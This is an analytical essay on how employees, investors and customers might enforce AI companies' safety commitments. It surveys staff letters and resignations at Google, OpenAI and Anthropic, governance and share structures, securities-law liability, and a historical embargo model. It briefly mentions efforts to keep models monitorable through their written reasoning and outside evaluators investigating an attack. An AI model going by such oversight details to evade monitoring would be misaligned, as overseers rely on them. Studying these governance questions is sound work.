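In 2018 Google was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI under Project Maven. About 4,000 employees, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and publish a policy against building technology for war. They made no threats in the letter, though about a dozen people resigned. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers also refused to build a security feature that Google needed to win other sensitive military work.

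That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

The Google protest is the best counterexample to the idea that employees won't act against their own leaders on principle. The signers expected no financial gain, and nobody had promised them jobs elsewhere. But Google also gave up fairly little. The contract reportedly started at around $9 million, although managers hoped for much more, and Google's revenue that year was over $130 billion. In the deterrence inequality, *G* was small, so even a modest threat to recruitment and morale could outweigh it. It also helped the staff that everyone could see whether Google had dropped the contract.

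On 4 February 2025 Google removed the pledge. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values to support national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and benefits that substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. These promises are much harder to check than a ban on weapons.

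The removal comes closest to a plain retreat from a commitment that employees had won. Some staff criticised it on internal message boards, and the Alphabet Workers Union, which represents a small minority of Google's workers, complained that nobody had consulted employees. Staff did not protest on the scale of 2018. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were trying to join a union, partly because of the change, and that at least five people had quit. Google did not restore the pledge.

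Protesting had become riskier by then. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 workers after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. The removal was also an amendment, so employees had no particular project to refuse.

Even while the pledge was in force, it had helped employees less than they might have hoped. In May 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees wrote to their leaders that military contracts went against Google's AI principles. Google said it was complying with them, and Time reported that August that the signers had received no meaningful response. The pledge named weapons, while the contracts were for general computing services that a military might use, so employees and managers could disagree about whether Google had broken the pledge.

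### Resignations and the right to warn

At OpenAI, employees responded to safety disputes in 2024 mainly by leaving. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May and wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded with a public note defending the company's commitment to safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). About half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left in the few months up to August, Fortune (2024) reported.

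The departures put less pressure on OpenAI than their number would suggest, because people left one at a time, for various reasons, and made no joint demand that the company could meet to keep them. Most of their colleagues seemed content, and jobs at OpenAI were still highly sought after, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The result resembles the earlier example of the team of 100, in which each resignation leaves fewer people who would refuse to work on the next launch.

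In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Internal Revolt Over Safety and Transparency*, the letter asked AI companies to let staff take concerns to boards, regulators and the public without retaliation. The signers made no threat, and there were very likely too few of them to make an effective one.

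Every current OpenAI employee who signed the letter did so anonymously. Anonymity protected them from their managers but also hid them from colleagues who might have joined them. OpenAI had dropped its most restrictive exit terms the month before. California later gave some employees legal protection, but it falls well short of a general right to warn the public.

Former employees had more success with a narrower request. In 2025 a group of them joined others in urging state regulators to halt OpenAI's planned restructuring and ensure that its nonprofit kept control, Fortune reported. OpenAI replied that the change would strengthen the nonprofit. That May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced that the nonprofit would retain control. The former employees no longer had jobs at OpenAI to lose, and they were appealing to officials who could block the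 plan. The episode is good evidence that insiders can help an outside enforcer, but it offers little evidence of what employees can do without one.

### Letters during the Pentagon dispute

In February 2026, while the US Defense Department was pressing Anthropic to lift its limits on military use of Claude, employees of Google and OpenAI published a joint letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of both companies to stand with Anthropic and refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Hundreds signed, some anonymously.

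The letter argued that the government could play the companies off against each other only while none of them knew where the others stood. This applies Chwe's point about common knowledge to rivals, and it makes sense because a company that expects its competitors to give in has less reason to hold out. Altman had already said publicly that he shared Anthropic's main limits, so the signers at OpenAI were asking him to keep to his stated position. OpenAI made its own agreement with the department within days. Altman said the agreement respected those limits, but critics doubted that its wording did.

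In April more than 600 Google employees signed a second letter, this one asking for something leaders did not want to do. It urged Pichai to refuse classified military work because staff would have no way to know how the military was using their models. Within days, the press reported that Google had agreed to a classified deal anyway. Far fewer employees had signed than in 2018, military AI had become a much larger business, and the signers could no longer cite the weapons pledge, which Google had removed fourteen months earlier.

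### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is the largest employee statement about AI safety so far. It appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures from people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers, and the total later reached 1,171. According to the three researchers OpenAI fired that October, 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI.

The statement warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. It says society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing the most advanced AI development.

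Stan (2026) notes in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signers want governments to be able to slow AI down later if necessary, but are not asking for a slowdown now. They don't accuse any company of breaking a promise or say what they will do if the government ignores them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and senior managers at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed it. An engineer at either company could therefore sign without defying anyone who set their pay, so *c* in the signing rule from Tullock's argument was close to zero.

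The leaders' support makes sense because a developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, which wouldn't happen if they all slowed down together. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Employees who want more caution and executives who fear being overtaken can both support a limit that applies to everybody. They would be much more likely to disagree about delaying their own company's model while competitors carried on.

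John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He added that he would like AI laboratories to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

The statement probably created this kind of common knowledge. Someone at Meta who privately worried about automated research can now see that the company's chief scientist and hundreds of people at rival companies are willing to voice the same worry publicly. This could make it easier for the companies to negotiate, since none has to act as if it alone has doubts.

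Employees learn much less about whether their colleagues would resist a breach from a statement their leaders endorse than from one their leaders oppose. Suppose 20% of a company's staff would defy their leaders over a broken safety promise. If the leaders endorsed a statement, 90% of that group and 60% of everyone else might sign it. Then 27% of the signers would be people who would defy the leaders, only slightly more than the 20% among all staff. If the leaders opposed the statement, perhaps 50% of the first group and 2% of everyone else would sign. There would be far fewer signers, but 86% of them would be people who would defy the leaders.

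It's hard to connect any specific change in a developer's conduct to the statement. Anthropic's halt to general releases came four months later, and the signers had not asked for it. The request also casts doubt on the hope that AI companies can police themselves, because more than a thousand people who work at these companies, including several who run them, responded to competitive pressure by asking a government for help.

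### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the beginning of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use) and had coined the term "pacing", which the July statement made popular.

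OpenAI said it had dismissed the safety team members for mishandling sensitive information. AP reported the company's statements that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Fortune that there was a pattern of misconduct involving several violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*). But it did not say publicly what information was involved or what each person had done.

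Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account on 8 October in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the board's safety committee and two other groups that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI, and posted it online.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the attack. He says the company told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter says the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was writing the rules for it while it was under way.

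Balesni was working with other companies on an agreement to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can still detect bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. He says that board members and senior executives knew about the work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to The Information.

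A later Wall Street Journal report, published on 22 October, somewhat complicates their account. The Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), which relays the Journal's report, adds that OpenAI considered the messaging app, Signal, unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the firings.

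A company with valuable secrets has good reason to worry about disappearing messages, but people also use them as an ordinary precaution when discussing sensitive subjects. Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was enforcing a reasonable security policy, punishing people for working too closely with its critics, or some of both.

In their letter, the three worried that other employees can't tell either. If conduct that was normal a month ago is now grounds for dismissal, they wrote, everyone at OpenAI "is left guessing where the line is". An unclear rule can deter more people than a clear one. Engineers who don't know what Korbak was fired for may decide not to contact METR at all, whereas if they knew that Signal was forbidden, they could call METR on an approved line.

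Wang urged her former colleagues to act, writing that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances and might not be the last unless employees "take a stand now". Silicon UK reported that OpenAI had fired two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 for allegedly leaking information.

The letter ends with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a slogan that hundreds of employees had posted in support of Altman in November 2023. The public response to the dismissals was much quieter. Forlini describes continuing argument inside the company, but two months later there is no public record of a walkout, a staff letter or a threat to resign over them.

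In both 2023 and 2026, OpenAI dismissed people for damaging trust and published no evidence. If concern for fair process had been the main reason 97% of the staff signed the 2023 letter, we would expect at least some organised protest in 2026. But the dismissal of three researchers did not threaten anyone's shares, the executives sided against the researchers, and no rival had offered jobs to everyone who objected.

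Other explanations are more innocent. Companies often fire people without publishing the details, and the sudden removal of a chief executive needs more explanation than the removal of three employees. OpenAI also sent staff a memo about the firings, which may have persuaded some of them. And Wang asked employees to take a stand without saying exactly what they should do, whereas the 2023 letter gave them a demand and a threat to sign.

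The three researchers got part of what they asked for in their letter. They had urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, and in November it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The researchers had also asked for open communication between staff and outside safety groups, but the agreements restrict contact with employees. The letter may have had little influence on the decision, because OpenAI had said before the firings that it would admit evaluators.

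### Jacob Coxon's resignation

One person acting alone got a much larger political reaction. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months as a researcher, wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology might kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he gave up his shares in the company when he left.

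Several people still at Anthropic backed his claim. One, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Their proposals included a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems, a pause on advanced AI and a special congressional committee. Solender also found little sign of urgency among the Republican leaders who controlled the House. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong.

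The New York City Council invited Coxon to testify at a 5 October hearing where Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would also appear. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend after the council warned that it could subpoena them. One bill before the council would give whistleblowers a share of any penalties that AI companies paid because of their reports.

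Coxon did not need a minimum number of colleagues to join him. Anthropic lost very little labour when he resigned, since it could easily replace a researcher who had been there for four months. But he had information that the public found credible, partly because he gave up valuable shares to disclose it and so was unlikely to be doing it for the money.

Coxon's colleagues gave up less by supporting him. They kept their jobs, and the danger he described was one that Anthropic's own leaders often discuss. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", but he was objecting to the whole race to build powerful AI and did not accuse Anthropic of breaching a particular safety commitment. The episode shows that one employee can draw politicians' attention, but whether that changes what a developer does depends on how the politicians respond.

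Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" four days after Coxon's post. The timing suggests that public alarm may have helped prompt the promise, but the Hugging Face attack had already put OpenAI under pressure to accept more scrutiny.

### When employees act together

The table compares the main cases. "Cost" means what the people who took part are known to have lost.

| Case | Addressed to | Leaders' position | People | Cost | What followed |
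|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven letter, 2018 | Google's chief executive | Opposed at first | About 4,000 | About a dozen resigned | Google let the contract lapse and published the pledge |
| Removal of Google's pledge, 2025 | Google's leaders | Made the change | About 300 sought to unionise | At least five resigned | Google did not restore the pledge |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | AI companies | Mixed | 13 | None known from signing | Some legal protection later |
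| We Will Not Be Divided, 2026 | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | Partly agreed | Hundreds | None known | OpenAI made a deal with disputed limits |
| Classified work letter, 2026 | Google's chief executive | Opposed | More than 600 | None known | Google reportedly made the deal |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | US government | Many signed | 1,171 | None known | No clear change in conduct |
| Researchers' letter, 2026 | OpenAI's safety bodies | Opposed | 3 | Had already lost their jobs | Outside evaluators arrived, with limits |
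| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | The public | Shared some of his concerns | 1 | Job and shares | Calls for legislation |

None of the letters in the table threatened to withhold labour. Nine Google engineers came closest to a strike when they refused to build a security feature, and they acted without a mass movement. A small team can stop a project if nobody else can do its work, so the participation threshold may be much lower for a few specialists than for the company as a whole. Most of a developer's staff have threatened to leave only once, in the November 2023 letter, and their aim was to bring back their chief executive.

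The record broadly supports the view that employees coordinate easily when their leaders agree with them or when joining has little downside, and rarely do so against their own leaders over safety. The two conditions are hard to separate, because signing a letter has little downside when leaders support it. Employee action at Google in 2018 is a real exception, as is, to a lesser extent, the reversal of OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024, which pressure from current and former staff helped bring about within days. In both cases the company could concede without delaying an important model.

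Public letters are also a biased sample of employee action, because successful deterrence leaves little evidence. If a manager drops a plan because the safety team objects, outsiders may never hear about it, even though the staff acted as the theory requires. A leader may even avoid a breach because they remember November 2023.

Many employees who stay silent may think that their company is careful enough, or that stopping would only help a less careful rival. Others may be afraid or unable to coordinate. Managers can't easily use a public petition to find out which reason applies, because employees who are too afraid to act are also too afraid to sign.

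A letter that stays sealed until enough people have signed it could help show whether fear of acting alone keeps employees quiet. Suppose a trusted outsider collects signatures for a demand that the company run a promised test, and publishes the names only if 500 employees sign. Nobody would have to go public first. If 600 people signed, fear of acting alone had probably been holding them back. If only 40 did, most of their colleagues may not have wanted to fight over the test, or may still have feared the consequences even alongside 499 others.

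## Whether investors can punish a developer

Investors could coordinate easily, without an open letter to find out what the others think. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, so two companies that together hold 28% could talk directly. Large investors also pay people to read filings, and in November 2023 OpenAI's backers organised within days. It is less clear whether investors would want to punish a profitable breach, or whether they have the votes to do it.

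### When a breach costs investors money

A breach benefits shareholders if it earns more than the company can expect to lose from it. Suppose skipping a month of promised tests brings in $500 million and raises the chance of a serious incident by one percentage point. The breach is profitable unless the incident would cost the company more than $50 billion in lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, gives Anthropic an expected value of $1.5 trillion, so the incident would have to lower its share price by more than about 3% to make the breach unprofitable.

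Some incidents would easily do that. A model that leaked the records of a few large banks could drive away customers in every industry that handles private data. Investors therefore have good reason to oppose breaches of safety commitments that are likely to hurt the company's own customers or to become public quickly. They have much less reason to oppose breaches whose harm is unlikely, delayed or hard to trace to the company.

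Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth. If an incident did $10 trillion of damage, the claims would bankrupt a $1.5 trillion company, but its shareholders would lose no more than if the damage had been $1.5 trillion. Other people would bear the remaining $8.5 trillion. Stricter liability would give shareholders more reason to care about safety, but only up to that limit, and the catastrophes that safety frameworks mainly address would exceed it.

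### Investors who own a little of everything

A pension fund that owns part of nearly every listed company, by contrast, bears some of the damage that one company does to the others. The legal scholar Madison Condon made this argument about climate change in 2020, and it applies fairly directly to AI.

Suppose a fund owns 1% of an AI developer and 1% of all other listed companies, which are together worth $60 trillion. A breach would add $10 billion to the developer's value but create a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that halves the value of everything else, an expected loss of $30 billion. The fund would gain $100 million on the developer and lose $300 million on average on the rest, so it should oppose the breach. Someone who owned only the developer's shares should favour it.

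One of several replies is that the fund's managers would get very little of the benefit. If they earn a yearly fee of 0.1% of the money they manage, avoiding a net loss of $200 million is worth about $200,000 a year to them, which might pay for one analyst. The other 99% of the benefit would go to investors who did nothing. This is the free-rider problem again, among people who are otherwise very good at coordinating.

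The numbers are also guesses. In the example, the fund should favour the breach if the chance of disaster is below one in 3,000, but nobody can measure a risk that finely. Another legal scholar, Roberto Tallarita, objected in 2023 that a manager owes separate duties to each fund it runs, and that a sacrifice may help one fund but hurt another.

A fund that holds shares across the whole market also owns part of the developer's rivals and suppliers. If a careful developer delays a product and loses sales to a competitor, the fund recovers much of that money through its shares in the competitor, so it should object to the delay less than other investors do. But the delay makes the fund safer only if the competitor is careful too. And if AI companies slow down together, the fund loses money on its shares in chipmakers.

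Many of Anthropic's biggest outside investors, unlike the pension fund, are also its suppliers. Zinner lists seven companies that bought $26 billion of shares privately when Anthropic listed in November 2026: Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. Five of them already sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Suppliers earn more when the developer trains and runs more models, so an investor that is also a supplier has a reason to dislike a pause apart from its effect on the shares.

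### Withholding money

Investors who are unhappy with a listed company usually sell their shares. This takes no money from the company, because another investor buys the shares. A lower share price makes pay in shares less attractive. It also makes new capital more expensive, but this matters only if the company needs new capital.

Anthropic will not need new financing for a while. Zinner reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated that it already had $131 billion. Together these sums are about three and a half times the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after September 2026. But Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over a longer period, so it will have to return to investors or lenders unless its profits grow enormously. In Myerson's theory, a leader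 tolerates accountability while supporters are still deciding whether to help. By that reasoning, the best time to demand a safety condition was before the listing, and the next good time is before another big round of financing.

Lenders already attach conditions to their money. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent for equipment. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but the rate is 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period" under the contract. Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets. The conditions Rijo describes concern chips and revenue, not safety, although Anthropic has blacked out large parts of the contracts.

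A lender could write a similar clause about safety, for example one that raises the interest rate if an independent evaluator reports that the company released a model without a promised test. Such a clause would give everyone an agreed definition of a violation and make the punishment automatic, and a court could enforce it. But some lender would have to want the clause enough to give up something else in the negotiation, and a company that sells chips is unlikely to do that.

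### What Anthropic's shareholders can vote on

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must file a registration statement, which describes its business, its risks and who controls it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
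| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's general vote covers most shareholder decisions, and the founders' single share would outvote all public investors combined. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the company's filing warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally can't change the result "regardless of how they vote". Amazon and Google, which own more than a quarter of the company, have no general vote.

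According to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026), any four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes. If no four agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so outside investors have real influence mainly when the founders are divided. For example, if three founders wanted to replace a director, three didn't and one abstained, the Class A shareholders would decide.

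The Class F share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have been at the company for a period of 90 days. Even then, investors would gain power slowly. KSL reports that the board will divide at that point into three groups serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors would face election in any year.

Earlier investors had a chance to object to the founders' control. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve it, and they evidently did, since it is in the charter. New investors didn't mind much either. Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion Class A shares for about $94 billion, or $83 each, and the price closed at $88.91 on the second day of trading. Investors have little financial reason to insist on votes. Lichtenberg cites research by the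 finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market.

### Who would have to agree to remove Anthropic's management

The main check on the founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to balance profit against a stated public purpose, so it may put safety ahead of profit. But Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form leaves directors accountable only to shareholders, which is why the company created the trust.

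*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. The trust now elects four of seven. The trustees choose their own successors. In late 2026 the trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One position was vacant.

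The trust can't stop a release itself. It has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the registration statement described in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). It does receive advance notice of some major decisions. Under the charter in force before the listing, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post. Otherwise the trustees have to work through the directors they choose.

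Suppose the trustees conclude that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has broken a safety commitment and should go.

1. A majority of the board would have to dismiss him. The trust's four directors are enough if they all agree. In October one of their four seats was empty, so the other three would have needed the support of Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, or the venture capitalist Yasmin Razavi.
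2. If the trust's directors refused, the trustees could replace them. They can do this freely for three of the four seats.
3. The fourth seat belongs to a "designated" director. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for this seat, or its removal of the director without cause. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee.
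4. If the committee refuses, the employees vote on the question.

The fourth seat could decide the outcome. If three of the trust's directors wanted to dismiss the chief executive but the designated director sided with the founders, the chief executive would survive by four votes to three. The trustees could then try to remove the designated director, and if the committee objected, the staff would vote. If Anthropic's employees felt as OpenAI's did in November 2023, the chief executive would stay. Outside investors have no part in any of these steps.

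This is presumably what Mowshowitz means when he concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Shareholders may have another way to overrule it. In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Before the listing, loops found no such power in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust's own agreement. Anthropic later filed that agreement with its registration statement.

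The structure gives the staff a formal role that OpenAI's staff never had. An employee vote is also safer and simpler than a letter threatening to resign, because employees answer a definite question and nobody has to quit. But they can vote only if the committee objects, and only on one director. Rijo adds that employees lose their voting shares if they join a rival, so those who leave in protest to join one can no longer vote.

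The founders have a large financial interest in what they decide. At the offer price, each founder's Class A shares are worth about $20 billion, although all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The trustees have no such interest, but they have less information and no staff of engineers. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier, quoted in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also points out that the founders helped choose the first trustees.

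Safety can benefit when investors have little power. Eleven days after trading began, Anthropic halted the general release of new advanced models, and shareholders who disliked the decision had no way to reverse it. Founders with ordinary voting rights might have worried about losing their jobs. The founders would have the same protection if they broke a commitment, so the less power investors have, the more safety depends on the founders' intentions.

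### OpenAI's simpler arrangement

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Stokel-Walker reports that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it but can appoint and remove every director. The other owners, including Microsoft and many employees, hold 74% but can't outvote the foundation on who sits on the board.

To remove OpenAI's chief executive over a breach, the foundation's directors would have to agree to do it and, if the company's board refused, replace that board. No founders' share or staff vote could block them. But many people sit on both boards, so directors who had approved a breach would have to discipline themselves. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without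 a vote.

Unlike Anthropic's trust, that safety committee can directly halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted this power in an agreement with California's attorney general, who therefore has some standing to object if the company ignores it. Normally, though, the chief executive or someone he names decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to intervene to stop it. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge how well such a company is governed because it has to publish so little.

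### Shareholder proposals at listed developers

Shareholders of a listed company can ask for a vote on their own proposals, but in the United States the board usually does not have to follow the result.

In December 2023, about 21% of the votes at Microsoft supported a proposal by the investment firm Arjuna Capital that the company report on the risks of misinformation produced by AI. Similar proposals in 2024 won about 18% at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and about 17% at Meta. All three failed, even though disclosing information about one kind of harm is much less to ask of a company than keeping a costly promise.

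The totals at Alphabet and Meta understate support among outside investors, because insiders at both companies hold shares with extra votes. If insiders cast 60% of the votes at Alphabet and all opposed the proposal, 18% overall would mean 45% of everyone else's votes were in favour. Such a result binds nobody, but it can work as a public signal because each fund manager learns how many others are unhappy. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% also applies to shareholder proposals, so no proposal they oppose can pass, but the vote could still show them how isolated they are.

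### When a false statement about safety breaks the law

US law leaves many of the promises in a safety framework voluntary, but a company that sells shares may not deceive investors about whether it keeps those promises. An investor who sues for fraud generally has to show that the company made a false statement about something important, that it knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the investor lost money as a result. Suing over a registration statement is easier because buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

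Investors can claim much more than the fines for breaking a safety framework. If Anthropic's registration statement had falsely described its safety testing, and the shares had fallen to $75 because this came out, investors who bought at $83 and still held their shares would have lost $8 a share. Across 1.127 billion shares, that is about $9 billion. The maximum penalty under California's AI law is $1 million per violation. Companies usually settle investor lawsuits for a fraction of the losses, but even a small fraction would considerably raise *L*, the developer's loss from punishment.

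The clearest precedents come from other industries. The Brazilian mining company Vale told investors in its sustainability reports that its dams met the strictest international standards. One of them collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Vale of misleading investors, and the company settled for $55.9 million in 2023. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle SEC charges over assurances it gave about the 737 MAX after the first of the plane's two fatal crashes. In both cases the SEC acted after people had died, and the money did not compensate the victims' families.

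This kind of enforcement has other gaps. A claim to "take safety seriously" is too vague to be false, and a company that openly weakens its framework hasn't deceived investors by doing so. Investors can also sue only if they lose money, so they have no claim over a lie that nobody exposes or a breach that doesn't lower the share price.

The law may already have influenced what Anthropic discloses. In its November statement to securities regulators, the company said it had met its threshold for speeding up AI research. Its report on its newest model, published a day earlier, did not say so. Anyone who bought the shares could sue over an omission from the statement to regulators, which gives a company a strong reason to include bad news. Anthropic has been listed for only about two weeks, so investors have had little time to challenge its safety statements in court.

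Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can also sue directors for failing to balance profit against the company's public purpose. Under Delaware law, investors in a listed company need $2 million of shares to sue, or 2% of the company if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million is about 24,000 shares, which one wealthy critic could buy. But directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a choice that some sensible person could approve. A board that carefully considered breaking a safety commitment and then broke it would probably win.

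Securities law may help enforce safety commitments more through employees than through investors. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. An engineer who knows that a company has lied to investors about a safety test can therefore expect a personal reward for reporting it, and can report it without colleagues joining in. A letter to the chief executive offers no such reward. On a settlement the size of Vale's, the reward would be about $5.6 million to $16.8 million.

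## Whether customers can punish a developer

Unlike a shareholder who sells, a customer who leaves takes money away from the company. Medieval merchants used the same sanction when they stopped trading with a foreign ruler who robbed them or let local people cheat them, but the ruler could weaken it by tempting some merchants to keep trading. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argue that merchant guilds solved this problem. Their model is the closest historical parallel to AI customers trying to punish a developer.

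### How a ruler could break an embargo

Suppose 100 foreign merchants trade in a port whose ruler can seize goods worth 5 from any of them. The first merchant to arrive adds 4 to the ruler's yearly toll income. Each further merchant adds slightly less, because the town already has more of the goods it wants, and the hundredth adds almost nothing. The ruler values income a year away at 0.9 times income today, so losing 1 every year, starting next year, is as bad as losing 9 today.

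The ruler gains 65 by robbing 13 merchants. If only the victims stay away afterwards, the ruler loses the tolls that the last 13 merchants add, about 3.6 a year. That loss is worth 33, so the robbery is still profitable. If all 100 merchants stay away for good, the ruler loses about 200 a year, which is worth 1,800 and far exceeds the gain.

The threat of an embargo would therefore protect everyone if merchants kept to it, but the ruler can lure them back. Once an embargo begins, the port is short of goods, and the first merchant to return would again add 4 a year, worth 36 to the ruler. Robbing that merchant would bring in only 5, so the ruler can offer a private deal, such as lower tolls, and the merchant has good reason to believe the promise of safety. The same is true of each later merchant until about 87 have returned. Apart from any discounts, the ruler has then lost no more than if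 only the victims had left. A ruler who foresees this has little reason to fear the embargo.

A guild could prevent this by fining or expelling members who went back early. Greif and his co-authors give the example of the Hansa, a league of mostly German trading towns, and the Flemish port of Bruges. German merchants had moved their trade away from Bruges in 1280 and won concessions, but by 1307 they were moving it away again. In 1358 the Hansa declared another embargo and threatened to permanently exclude any town or merchant that broke it. Bruges tried to split the merchants by offering privileges to individual towns. Kampen, which was outside the Hansa, accepted, but Cologne, a member, refused. Bruges came to terms with the Hansa in 1360.

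Harbord and von der Fehr (2012), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, argue that a guild had to be able to restrict its membership but did not have to punish members who broke an embargo. One reason numbers matter is that, with only 87 merchants in the example's port, each one's trade is worth more to the ruler than the goods he could seize. Merchants are then fairly safe even without an embargo.

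The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie goes further and sees merchant guilds mainly as cartels. In her account, rulers sold guilds exclusive trading rights and shared the profits with them, at the expense of consumers and of merchants who could not join. She also points to places where trade flourished and rulers protected foreign merchants whether or not they belonged to a guild.

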